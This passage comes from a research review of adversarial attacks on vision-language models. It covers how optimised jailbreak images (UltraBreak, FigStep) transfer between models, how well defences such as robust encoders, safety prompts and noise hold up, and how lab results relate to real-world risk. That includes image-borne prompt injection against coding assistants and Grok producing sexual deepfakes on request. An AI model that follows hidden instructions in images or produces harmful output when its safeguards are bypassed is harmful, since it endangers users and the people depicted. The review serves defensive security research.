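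Two of their experiments on VLMs support the theory. In the first, they optimised text jailbreaks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and the jailbreaks seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model. These VLMs are therefore not resistant to transferred jailbreaks in general. In the second, they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives in place of an image. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the connector had hindered the transfer of image attacks. The attack isn't practical, because a chatbot user can't upload such vectors.

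One weakness of the theory is that an image is part of a VLM's input, so under the simple version of the rule, jailbreak images should transfer. Gupta and colleagues reply that, to the language model, an image acts more like a change to its internal state. But misrecognition attacks reach the language model by the same route, and a different connector doesn't stop all of them. In the SGHA-Attack experiments, Wang and colleagues got the target description 96.4% of the time on LLaVA, which has a simple projection as its connector, and 95.7% on InstructBLIP, which uses a more complex query-based module.

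A possible explanation for these results is that the attacks differ in whether they rely on what connectors are trained to do. Developers train every connector to pass on what an ordinary picture shows. When an altered photograph makes the encoder produce its vector for an ambulance, any good connector will pass on an ambulance to the language model. An optimised jailbreak image can produce vectors unlike those of any ordinary picture, and nothing in training makes two connectors process such vectors in the same way.

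This account is plausible but untested, and it may be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues note that another team failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start and have no such connector. They suggest that these models also represent images too differently from one another for the attacks to transfer.

### Claims of transferable jailbreaks

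If the account is right, a jailbreak image should transfer better when it contains something that many models recognise, such as writing. FigStep, which presents the request as text in the image, works on many models without optimisation. Several teams also report that optimised images transfer.

*Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (Hao, Hooi and colleagues, 2024) optimised images on MiniGPT-4 and tested them on commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGLM and Qwen. Success rates were between 40% and 60% on 60 requests about illegal activity, malware and physical harm. These results don't show how much the optimised pattern contributed, because the attack used several images per request, each based on a picture that suited the topic, and the paper gives no rates for the commercial models without the attack. In its tests on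 open models, even a blank image raised the success rate considerably.

*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 38% to 53% on Gemini, depending on the set of requests, compared with less than 5% for a "vanilla attack". These figures compare two complete attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of the transferred image.

#### UltraBreak

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from UltraBreak, which Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) presented in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised a single image on one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL 7B, and paired it with many harmful requests. Their method differs from ordinary output matching in two main ways.

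Cui and colleagues first restrict the image by rotating, resizing and moving it at random at each step, and by penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. This produces smooth patterns that look somewhat like letters. They argue that these patterns transfer to other models because developers train many VLMs to read text.

Second, they reward answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The loss is

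$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\mu_t,\; \textstyle\sum_{j \ge t} w_{t,j}\, e_j\big)\Big),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average of all word vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each word at position $t$. The vectors $e_j$ represent the words of the target answer, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ favour those closest to the model's prediction. The loss can therefore fall when the model becomes more likely to begin with "1", as in a list of steps, and not only when it becomes more likely to begin with "Sure".

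UltraBreak also adds a typed instruction to begin the answer with a particular phrase, so the effect of the image has to be separated from that of the text. Cui and colleagues tested this on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Plain request | With the typed instruction | With the instruction and the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
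| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the typed instruction produced nearly all of the effect. On the other three models, the image raised the average from about 4% to 46%. An optimised image made without the restrictions reached only about 13% on the same three models, so the presence of an optimised image alone doesn't explain the increase. The restricted image did transfer to these models, which supports the suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that attackers might need to restrict the image.

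The comparison with older methods also supports the 2025 result. UMK, which optimises an image and some text together, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate but averaged only 5.2% on five other models, about the same as with no attack. UltraBreak averaged 52.2% on those five. Its advantage over FigStep, measured on another set of requests, was much smaller (an average of 71.1% against 66.5%), although FigStep needs a new image for each request.

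Cui and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier to judge whether each response fulfilled the harmful request. This is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases, but a HarmBench classifier was one of the two that Schaeffer and colleagues had set aside. A second measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a response is, also rose on every model tested, for example from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL.

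The results on commercial models are much weaker:

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of about 50 requests per model. If so, the gains amount to five to seven extra successes on each of the first three models and one on GPT-5. The first three are also small, cheap models, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests when testing them.

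UltraBreak therefore shows that jailbreak images can transfer between VLMs with different origins. This doesn't contradict the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, who used ordinary output matching and no typed instruction. It also doesn't show that a single image can jailbreak a leading assistant. Cui and colleagues say the attack transfers less well to these assistants because of their size, since in their tests a larger surrogate improved transfer and a larger victim reduced it. A larger surrogate might close the gap, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably also differ from the open models in their safety training, and the experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

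## Does a defence against one kind of attack help against the others?

Some defences help against more than one kind of attack, but none of those described below protects against misrecognition, unfamiliar images and jailbreaks all at once. A defence can change how a model perceives an image or which requests it refuses. Misrecognition is a failure of perception, so training the model to refuse does little to prevent it. A harmful request written in an image does call for refusal, because the model already reads it correctly. Optimised jailbreak images exploit weaknesses in both perception and refusal, so a better encoder can make them less effective.

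| Defence | Misrecognition | Ordinary and unfamiliar images | Jailbreaks | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps only if the model refuses a whole topic | No help | Main purpose | Yes, and optimised images beat it on open models |
| Robust vision encoder | Helps against small changes | Lowers accuracy | Weakens optimised images | Yes, in the two main studies |
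| Added safety prompt | Little effect | Lowers accuracy somewhat | Helps against written requests | One small test |
| Noise or compression | Helps against some attackers | Can lower accuracy | Weakens optimised images | Noise only, and it failed against the best-informed attacker |
| Rephrasing and voting | Helps in some tests | Helps | No evidence | Yes, but with a weak attack |
| More varied training data | No help without adversarial examples | Helps | Possibly, if it includes refusals | Yes, and accuracy fell to 0% |

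### Attackers who know the defence

An attack on a defended model can fail because no damaging image exists within the budget, or because the attacker's search didn't find one. In the second case, someone who knows how the defence works can often fix the search. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe how often this has happened with image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven merely made gradients hard to use, and got round all seven. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen later defences they tried.

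Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust CLIP* that a defence can look almost perfect if it is tested only with attacks made for the undefended model. They altered photographs to spoil the captions of LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, then showed them to LLaVA with a more robust encoder. The caption score was 105.3, about the same as for untouched photographs. When they altered the photographs against the robust encoder itself, with the same budget of 4/255, the score fell to 40.9.

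### Refusal training

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, give a rough idea of how much refusal training helps against jailbreaks. They optimised an image on MiniGPT-4 by Niu and colleagues' method and tried it on two versions of LLaVA. The image succeeded on 28% of requests with the version built on Llama 2, which has had extensive safety training, and on 34% with the version built on Vicuna. The difference is small, and some of it may be because the Llama 2 version was also larger. An attacker with access to a model's weights can do far better. Schaeffer and colleagues' images jailbroke every open model they attacked, with or without safety training.

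The ETH Zurich team considers refusal training irrelevant to misrecognition, and this holds for most of its examples. For instance, a rule that protected users from the disguised acne drug would have to forbid all judgements about medicines from photographs. The partial exception is the drug-dealing story, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name anyone, but they did not refuse when the story was about a death.

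Training can also affect how much a model explains, and explanations help users catch mistakes. After Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of worn-out, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the shoes and cited their "Air Jordan styling", a clue that something was wrong. The researchers suggest encouraging models to explain their reasoning so that users can spot such errors. Training of this kind can therefore limit or expose an error of perception, but it can't correct one.

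### Training the encoder on adversarial examples

Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, starts from a finished CLIP encoder and works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary photograph $x$ through the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ and record its vector.
2. Use ten steps of PGD to find the altered photograph $z$ whose vector, in the copy being trained, lies furthest from the recorded one.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to bring the vector of $z$ back towards the recorded one.
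4. Repeat with other photographs.

In symbols, the copy $\phi$ learns to minimise

$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's vector, it fits into an existing VLM without retraining the connector or language model. This training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to give altered pictures the right ImageNet label. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA tends to overfit.

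These are the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B, with one encoder trained at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255:

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score, untouched photographs | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
| Caption score, attacked at 4/255 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| Questions about text in images, untouched | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% |
| Attacker's chosen sentence appears, 4/255 | 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

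In these tests, the attacker knew about the defence and ran 10,000 optimisation steps to try to make the model output each target sentence. The sentences included a false claim about vaccines, a link to a website and a command to send an email, so the encoder stopped optimised prompt injections as well as misinformation. However, it also made the model less accurate on ordinary images, especially at reading text.

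Schlarmann and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak against each encoder, using 40 harmful requests. The table gives the number that succeeded:

| Change allowed | Original CLIP | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

With perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack added 12 successes with the original encoder and 2 with the robust one. But the language model complied with about a third of the requests without any attack, which no encoder can fix. The protection also weakened at 64/255, and a malicious user can make even larger perturbations. A robust encoder therefore protects better against attacks on honest users than against jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues call their jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

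They also wrote that stealthy attacks on users were "no longer possible" with their encoder, having tested budgets up to 4/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE at a higher image resolution and found that targeted attacks largely succeeded at 8/255, the budget that the ETH Zurich team used for most of their images. They also ran a stronger untargeted attack on several versions of LLaVA:

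| Encoder and training | Caption score, untouched | Caption score, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoder trained on adversarial examples from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| The same, with adversarial examples in LLaVA's own training too | 92.1 | 43.5 |

The better encoders were trained on adversarial versions of a huge collection of captioned web images. Malik and colleagues think FARE does worse because it must stay close to CLIP's original vectors. Adding adversarial examples to LLaVA's own training helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the score on untouched photographs to 54.8 and left the model as vulnerable as before.

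Malik and colleagues report that their robust models also wrote much less toxic text under white-box jailbreaks, without any training on jailbreaks. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had reported similar resistance with a large-scale robust encoder.

The evidence for Sim-CLIP+, the encoder that Hossain and Imteaj propose, is weaker. It cut the success rate of Niu and colleagues' attack from 28% to 15% on the Llama 2 version of LLaVA, but the test used 25 requests, so the difference is about three successful attacks. The attack image was optimised on MiniGPT-4, so it was not adapted to the new encoder. Hossain and Imteaj also list obscured gradients as a benefit of their training, although attackers had got round seven defences that obscured gradients by 2018.

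Hossain and Imteaj also tested HADES, an attack that combines a written request, a harmful picture and an optimised pattern. Its success rate on requests about violence fell from 84% to 64%. Part of the drop may be because robust encoders read text less well, which would stop the attack without making the model more likely to refuse. Hossain and Imteaj report almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but when Malik and colleagues retrained the closely related Sim-CLIP, LLaVA's score on one set of captions fell from 121.3 to 106.8.

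### Safety prompts

A safety prompt is an addition to the user's input that tells the model to check for harm. It is usually text, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, add a 30-pixel border around the image as well. They average the model's internal state over 470 harmful requests that it refuses and, separately, over 470 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction that represents harmfulness. They then train the border's pixels so that harmful requests move the model's state further along this direction and harmless ones do not.

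They tested the border on FigStep, which writes the request in the image, and on MME, a benchmark of general ability:

| Model | Defence | FigStep requests resisted | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | None | 43.0% | 1,818 |
| | Text prompt | 44.2% | 1,538 |
| | Text prompt and border | 84.2% | 1,602 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | None | 73.6% | 2,288 |
| | Text prompt | 96.8% | 2,096 |
| | Text prompt and border | 99.2% | 2,146 |

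The effect came mainly from the border on LLaVA and almost entirely from the text prompt on Qwen. Both models lost some general ability, mostly on the perception part of MME.

Zhang, Li and colleagues assume a black-box attacker. Their one white-box test used 100 requests with optimised images, and the model resisted 93% of them, compared with 81% when the border contained random pixels. It's unclear from their description whether the attacker optimised the images with the border in place, and therefore how much this attacker knew.

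The border should do nothing for a user with a disguised medicine box, because asking whether a supplement is safe in pregnancy is a harmless request. A text prompt could warn the model that the image may be altered. Malik and colleagues tried such warnings on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, but they helped only marginally against the stronger attack used in that study. An earlier study found the same prompts useful against a weaker attack.

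### Changing the image or the question

Some defences alter the image before the model receives it, to try to disrupt the attacker's finely tuned pattern. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked photographs, the cosine similarity between their vectors and those of the clean originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and optimised the image over many noisy copies, but it failed against a white-box attacker who adapted fully to it. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know how the image is processed.

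Real attackers may already have prepared for such changes. Zhang and colleagues randomly varied the image while optimising it, and report that a screenshot of any of their altered images still fools reverse image search.

Hossain and Imteaj tested DiffPure against jailbreaks. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image generator. On the Llama 2 version of LLaVA, it cut the average rate of toxic traits from 30.4% to 15.2% under an attack at 128/255, but only from 20.8% to 17.4% at 16/255. Hossain and Imteaj didn't optimise the attack images to survive the cleaning. Methods like this are unlikely to stop FigStep, because a request written in the image stays readable after mild noise or compression.

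*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler ones, such as what colour an object is. The VLM answers all fifteen, and a vote decides the final answer. With LLaVA 1.5 7B under a PGD attack at 2/255, accuracy on a set of everyday questions rose from 44.5% to 75.4%. It also rose from 62.5% to 75.8% on untouched pictures of familiar objects in unusual forms and settings, so the method helps with generalisation too. On the 13B model, the full version took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5.

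Xu and colleagues did test attackers who knew the defence and optimised the image over many rewordings, and the defended model's accuracy on the everyday questions never fell below 70%. But their attack was weak, so the defence may still fail against a stronger one. Their attack left the undefended model with 44.5% accuracy, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, at the same budget and on the same model and question set, left it with 2.9%. The samples differed, but not by enough to explain the gap.

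PDA also did little against encoder matching, the method behind the disguised medicine box. Under one such attack, it raised accuracy on the unusual pictures from 56% to 61%. On LLaVA it adds 13 to 15 points even on unaltered pictures, so a 5-point gain isn't evidence that it counters the attack. This is expected, because encoder matching doesn't depend on how the user words the question. Xu and colleagues tested PDA on question answering, classification and captioning, but not on jailbreaks. PDA might even help a jailbreak attacker by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

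### More varied training data

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and handles unfamiliar ones well, but the variety of its training data alone did not protect it against attacks. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, it correctly labelled 87.9% of a collection of artworks and other renditions of common objects, and 59.6% of a collection of sketches. Adversarial changes of up to 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

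Adversarial training has the opposite effect, preserving more accuracy under attack but sometimes reducing it on unattacked images. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 correctly labelled 61.6% of the renditions under the same attack and 80.2% without it. On satellite photographs, which are very different from the ImageNet pictures used in its training, accuracy without any attack fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

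Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA did better when its image encoder was adversarially trained on varied web images rather than on ImageNet alone. With the ImageNet encoder, its caption score was 54.3 on unaltered photographs and 7.3 under their stronger attack. With the web-image encoder, it scored 96.1 and 41.6. The web-image encoder was also larger, so the variety of training images may not account for the whole difference.

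For jailbreaks, the variety would have to be in the requests the model learns to refuse. Gong and colleagues attribute FigStep's success to safety training that covers typed requests but not requests written in images, which suggests adding examples of written ones. The DAVSP border does this on a small scale. It was trained on 600 harmful examples from a different benchmark, yet it nearly doubled LLaVA's resistance to FigStep. An attacker who knows which formats the training covered can still look for one it missed.

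## What does a successful attack in a paper say about real-world risk?

A successful attack in a paper proves that a model can fail in a particular way. The risk also depends on how many people try the attack, whether their victims notice, and how much harm it adds to what the attackers could already do. As a rough formula,

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times q \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of real attempts, $p$ is the chance that the model fails, $q$ is the chance that the people involved go along with the result, and $h$ is the extra harm each time. Most papers measure only $p$, for an attacker with whatever access the researchers had. If nobody attempts the attack, $N$ is 0, and even an attack with a 100% success rate does no harm.

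### The conditions between a result and harm

| Condition | Misinformation | Jailbreak | Generalisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker must get the picture in front of an honest user's assistant | The user uploads it | Needs no attacker |
| Transfer | Needed against closed models | Needed against closed models | Not needed |
| Control of the prompt | Usually lacking, which limits the possible falsehoods | Complete | The questions should resemble those of real users |
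| People | The victim must not notice | The user is willing | Users may or may not spot an ordinary mistake |
| Motive | Profit, politics or malice | A wish for forbidden output | None |
| No easier route | The attack must beat ordinary lies and doctored pictures | The attack must beat plain requests and text jailbreaks | Does not apply |
| Added harm | What the assistant's endorsement adds to the lie | What the user could not have got elsewhere | What the mistake costs, and how often such images occur |

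Researchers feed their images straight into the model, so it is easy to overlook whether a real attacker could do the same. According to a technical article from NVIDIA, real attackers rarely control every pixel of an image. For example, someone who wants to fool a security camera can usually change only the objects in front of it. Chatbots are an exception, because whoever uploads or posts a picture controls the whole file.

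Optimised jailbreak images transfer to other models much less reliably than misrecognition attacks do. An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need the image to transfer, but a jailbreak image then adds little harm, because the attacker can usually remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

An attacker who wants to convince people that an assistant endorsed a lie can fake a screenshot of its answer in a minute. A reply that Grok posts publicly on X is harder to fake, because anyone can check that it came from Grok's account. Altering an image to make the assistant endorse the lie therefore helps the attacker most when the answer appears in public or when victims ask the question themselves.

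When Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested content filters, the image generators refused every request that came with an unaltered picture, which ruled out that easier route. Simpler tricks may still work. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested the commercial moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google without inside access and reports that simple image transformations can break such systems.

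News coverage often leaves out these conditions. The university news release *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) warns that a picture of a panda can act as a "skeleton key" to a business's AI agent. The underlying research showed that altered images could jailbreak small models of the kind businesses use for accounting or customer service. To exploit this, a customer would have to send the agent an image that works on its particular model. Any harmful text would go to the customer who asked for it, which might embarrass the business but would rarely do further harm. The danger is greater if the agent can issue refunds or open private files, but the release doesn't distinguish between these cases.

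### The dispute over small perturbations

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences against small perturbations had little to do with security. In the usual setup, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They called such setups "abstract, toy games". They looked for a real product that someone could attack only by making an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. In the scenarios that other papers used as motivation, they found that attackers had better options:

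| Scenario | Attack in the literature | Better option for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Making a self-driving car miss a stop sign | Subtly alter the sign | Knock the sign over or put a bag over it |
| Avoiding a traffic-camera fine | Make the camera misread the number plate, which leads to human review | Use a spray that ruins any photograph of the plate |
| Cashing a cheque for too much | Make the machine misread the amount, which a bank teller can check | Forge the cheque in the ordinary way |
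| Entering a restricted area as someone else | Wear patterned glasses that fool the face-recognition camera | Wear a realistic mask that also fools the guard |

They added that defences against small changes can make a system less secure. Many of these defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary images until the system gets one wrong. The defences also gave little protection against larger changes. The best one at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, failed completely when the attacker altered only the background. Lines drawn across the digit at random angles fooled it after a median of six tries.

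Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019. They accepted that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, and that a model which resists small changes may still fall to other attacks. But they argued that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The reasoning is that a realistic attacker has more freedom. If the set $\mathcal{S}$ of small changes lies inside the set $\mathcal{A}$ of everything the attacker can do, the worst result in $\mathcal{A}$ is at least as bad:

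$$\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} L(f(x'), y) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x'), y).$$

This holds only if a realistic attacker can also find those changes. Many experiments give the attacker the model's weights, which someone attacking a commercial assistant doesn't have. The prediction has held up well for misrecognition, where small changes misled open models in 2023 and commercial assistants by 2026. Optimised jailbreak images are a counterexample, because they rarely work on models other than the ones they were built on.

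The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Gilmer and colleagues mainly doubt that resisting small changes makes a system secure, and Carlini and colleagues agree that it may not. They disagree about whether it matters when a system fails to resist such changes. A car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign has failed a realistic test, but even if that failure were fixed, someone could still knock the sign over.

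Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers, and the first records where he disagreed with his co-authors. They suggested that a model with more possible errors should be easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might help security later.

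Zhang and colleagues accept much of the earlier criticism. They write that stickers and other simple methods often achieved the same ends as adversarial examples, which had little practical effect for more than a decade. In their view, this has changed because people now use VLMs as trusted authorities. Invisibility makes the harm possible, because a user who can't see the alteration has no reason to doubt the answer.

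This is a good answer to the demand for a realistic system with a plausible attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues had allowed that such a scenario might emerge. But the altered picture only has to look ordinary, not identical to the original, and they had recommended studying this looser rule. The chance that a victim goes along with the result, $q$, also remains unknown without a test on human viewers.

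### How likely attacks are where the model is used

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a philosophical reason to look beyond what an attacker could do. On a common view, people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it, a condition philosophers call safety. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver in an area full of fake barns happens to look at one of the few real ones. He correctly believes that he sees a barn, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

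A person who glances at a barn in ordinary countryside knows it is a barn, even though someone could in principle have built a fake one there. Vandenburgh argues that we should judge AI models the same way. People are easy to fool too, yet we still learn from our eyes and from what others tell us. Whether we can rely on a model depends on how likely attacks are where it is used. A hospital that controls which scans reach its model can therefore rely on it more safely than a social network could rely on the same model. On social media, Vandenburgh says, models may need to resist attacks themselves, because the platform can't secure what users post and some users have a reason to cheat.

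The frequency of attacks also affects honest users. Suppose an assistant correctly tells someone that the supplement in her photograph is safe in pregnancy. She can know this from the answer if only one in a million such photographs actually shows a disguised acne drug. But if one in ten does, she can't be sure, even though her own photograph is genuine.

The likelihood of attack also determines whether a defence is worth its cost. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that come from attackers, $\Delta_c$ the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary images, and $\Delta_a$ the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, the defence pays off when

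$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c + \Delta_a}.$$

For one defended classifier, Gilmer and colleagues cite a break-even point of 7.1%. On artworks and other renditions of objects, the robust encoder FARE lost 7.7 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 61.6 points under attack, so its break-even point is 7.7 / (7.7 + 61.6), or about 11%. Few services can expect one in nine of their images to come from attackers. But if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 1.2%.

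### Five tries at 22.2%

In the ETH Zurich celebrity test, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the attacker's chosen person for 22.2% of the altered photographs. An attacker who can prepare several images needs only one that works. If each has a chance $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.222$ and $n = 5$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.778^5$, or about 71%. Twelve attempts would raise it to 95%. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could keep trying variants. With 20 independent attempts, at least one would get through 64% of the time.

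The calculation assumes that the attacker can test images in private, for example through a paid interface to the model or a private social media account, and then post only the one that worked. If every attempt is public, the failures may expose the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a forbidden picture. An attacker who would be banned after one failure effectively has one attempt, with a 22.2% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the private test uses the same model as the public service, and that the image works again when the victim submits it.

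Independence fails when some targets are harder than others. Suppose the attack has a 44.4% chance for half of all pairs of people and no chance for the rest. The average is still 22.2%, but an attacker who needs one particular pair, drawn at random, would succeed within five attempts only 47% of the time. In the extreme case where each pair always works or never works, five attempts are no better than one. Such differences can only lower the chance for an attacker who needs one particular pair, but they help an attacker who can look for an easy one. The ETH Zurich results vary by pair, for example with the gender of the two people.

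Retries help jailbreak users too. They have no victim to hide the failures from, but the provider may notice a series of refused requests.

If a model misreads 22.2% of foggy photographs, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of five users will get a wrong answer. That 71% means almost nothing for a generalisation test, because nobody picks out the wrong answer and uses it, and the users who get right answers are unaffected. With enough users, the chance of at least one error approaches 100% for any model that ever makes mistakes, so it can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one. The useful figure is the error rate per photograph, 22.2%.

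### What happens outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have documented anyone other than a researcher using an optimised image to mislead or jailbreak a deployed VLM. Zhang and colleagues also treat such attacks as a future possibility, and recommend limiting the reach of VLM answers "if" attacks like theirs start to appear.

#### Easier routes in practice

One of the worst known abuses of an image model needed no attack on its perception: in late 2025, users of X got Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, simply by asking. Altering an image could have added little while plain requests worked. X then tightened its rules for pictures of women, and Zhang and colleagues found that pictures altered so that women were classified as men usually got past the new filter. Blocking plain requests can therefore make an attack worthwhile. Even then, the added harm depends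 on whether abusers could get the same pictures from another generator with weaker rules.

People also use simple methods to get past text filters. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) collects 5,002 real messages that evaded moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The messages' writers replaced words with others that sound alike, split characters into parts, inserted symbols or used coded expressions. The collection contains only text, so it can't show how often people try to evade image filters.

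Evidence from other areas of security is similar. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) cites a study of a working phishing-page detector, which found small traces of adversarial inputs but none that used a published attack. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detectors, explaining that outsiders have no access to these systems' gradients and usually can't query them.

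That explanation applies much less to VLMs. Anyone can query a commercial assistant, and attackers can compute gradients on public CLIP encoders instead of on the assistant. The lack of gradient-based attacks on network security is therefore only weak evidence that attackers won't use them against VLMs.

#### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection has already spread beyond research, but the documented cases use text. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden instructions on real web pages and counts 22 techniques for writing and hiding them. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained instructions for any AI system reviewing the advert to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

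The image versions are still demonstrations. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* describes an attack by the security firm Trail of Bits on products that shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, as many do. The hidden instruction becomes visible only in the smaller copy. In July 2026, Sood reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that researchers had used an image file to target AI coding assistants, which could be made to expose sensitive data. Both attacks meet the access condition because they work on real products. Whether criminals adopt them will depend partly on whether hiding text on a web page remains easier.

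#### Incident records and official guidance

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue grades techniques as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", which helps to separate laboratory results from real use. Acquiring public AI models and data has the highest grade, "Realized". An attack that uses a surrogate model has to start with this step, but so do many other kinds of attack.

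Some cases in the catalogue are tests, including two that PromptRiskDB copied from ATLAS. In *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*, Microsoft's own security testers used an automated system that kept altering an image until a Microsoft product misclassified it. In *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's testers fooled a commercial face-identification service. Such tests are better evidence than an experiment on an isolated model because they involve real products, but they don't show that criminals do the same.

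*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, the defender could have largely prevented the harm with ordinary security measures. In still others, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack the system that way.

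In a fact sheet, MITRE reports that an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million. A face-recognition system is not a VLM, and "adversarial attack" can cover much more than optimised pixels. But the case does show that criminals will attack image recognition when there is enough money in it.

Attackers may also ignore the model and attack the computers that run it. In a September 2025 talk, Liaghati of MITRE included attacks on the systems that host AI among recent malicious incidents. Making a VLM more robust to altered images would not prevent such attacks.

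OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language models. According to Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, the new definition covers images, audio, video and inputs that users may not be able to see. The entry describes how instructions can reach a model but doesn't estimate how often anyone sends them in an image.

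#### Would anyone notice?

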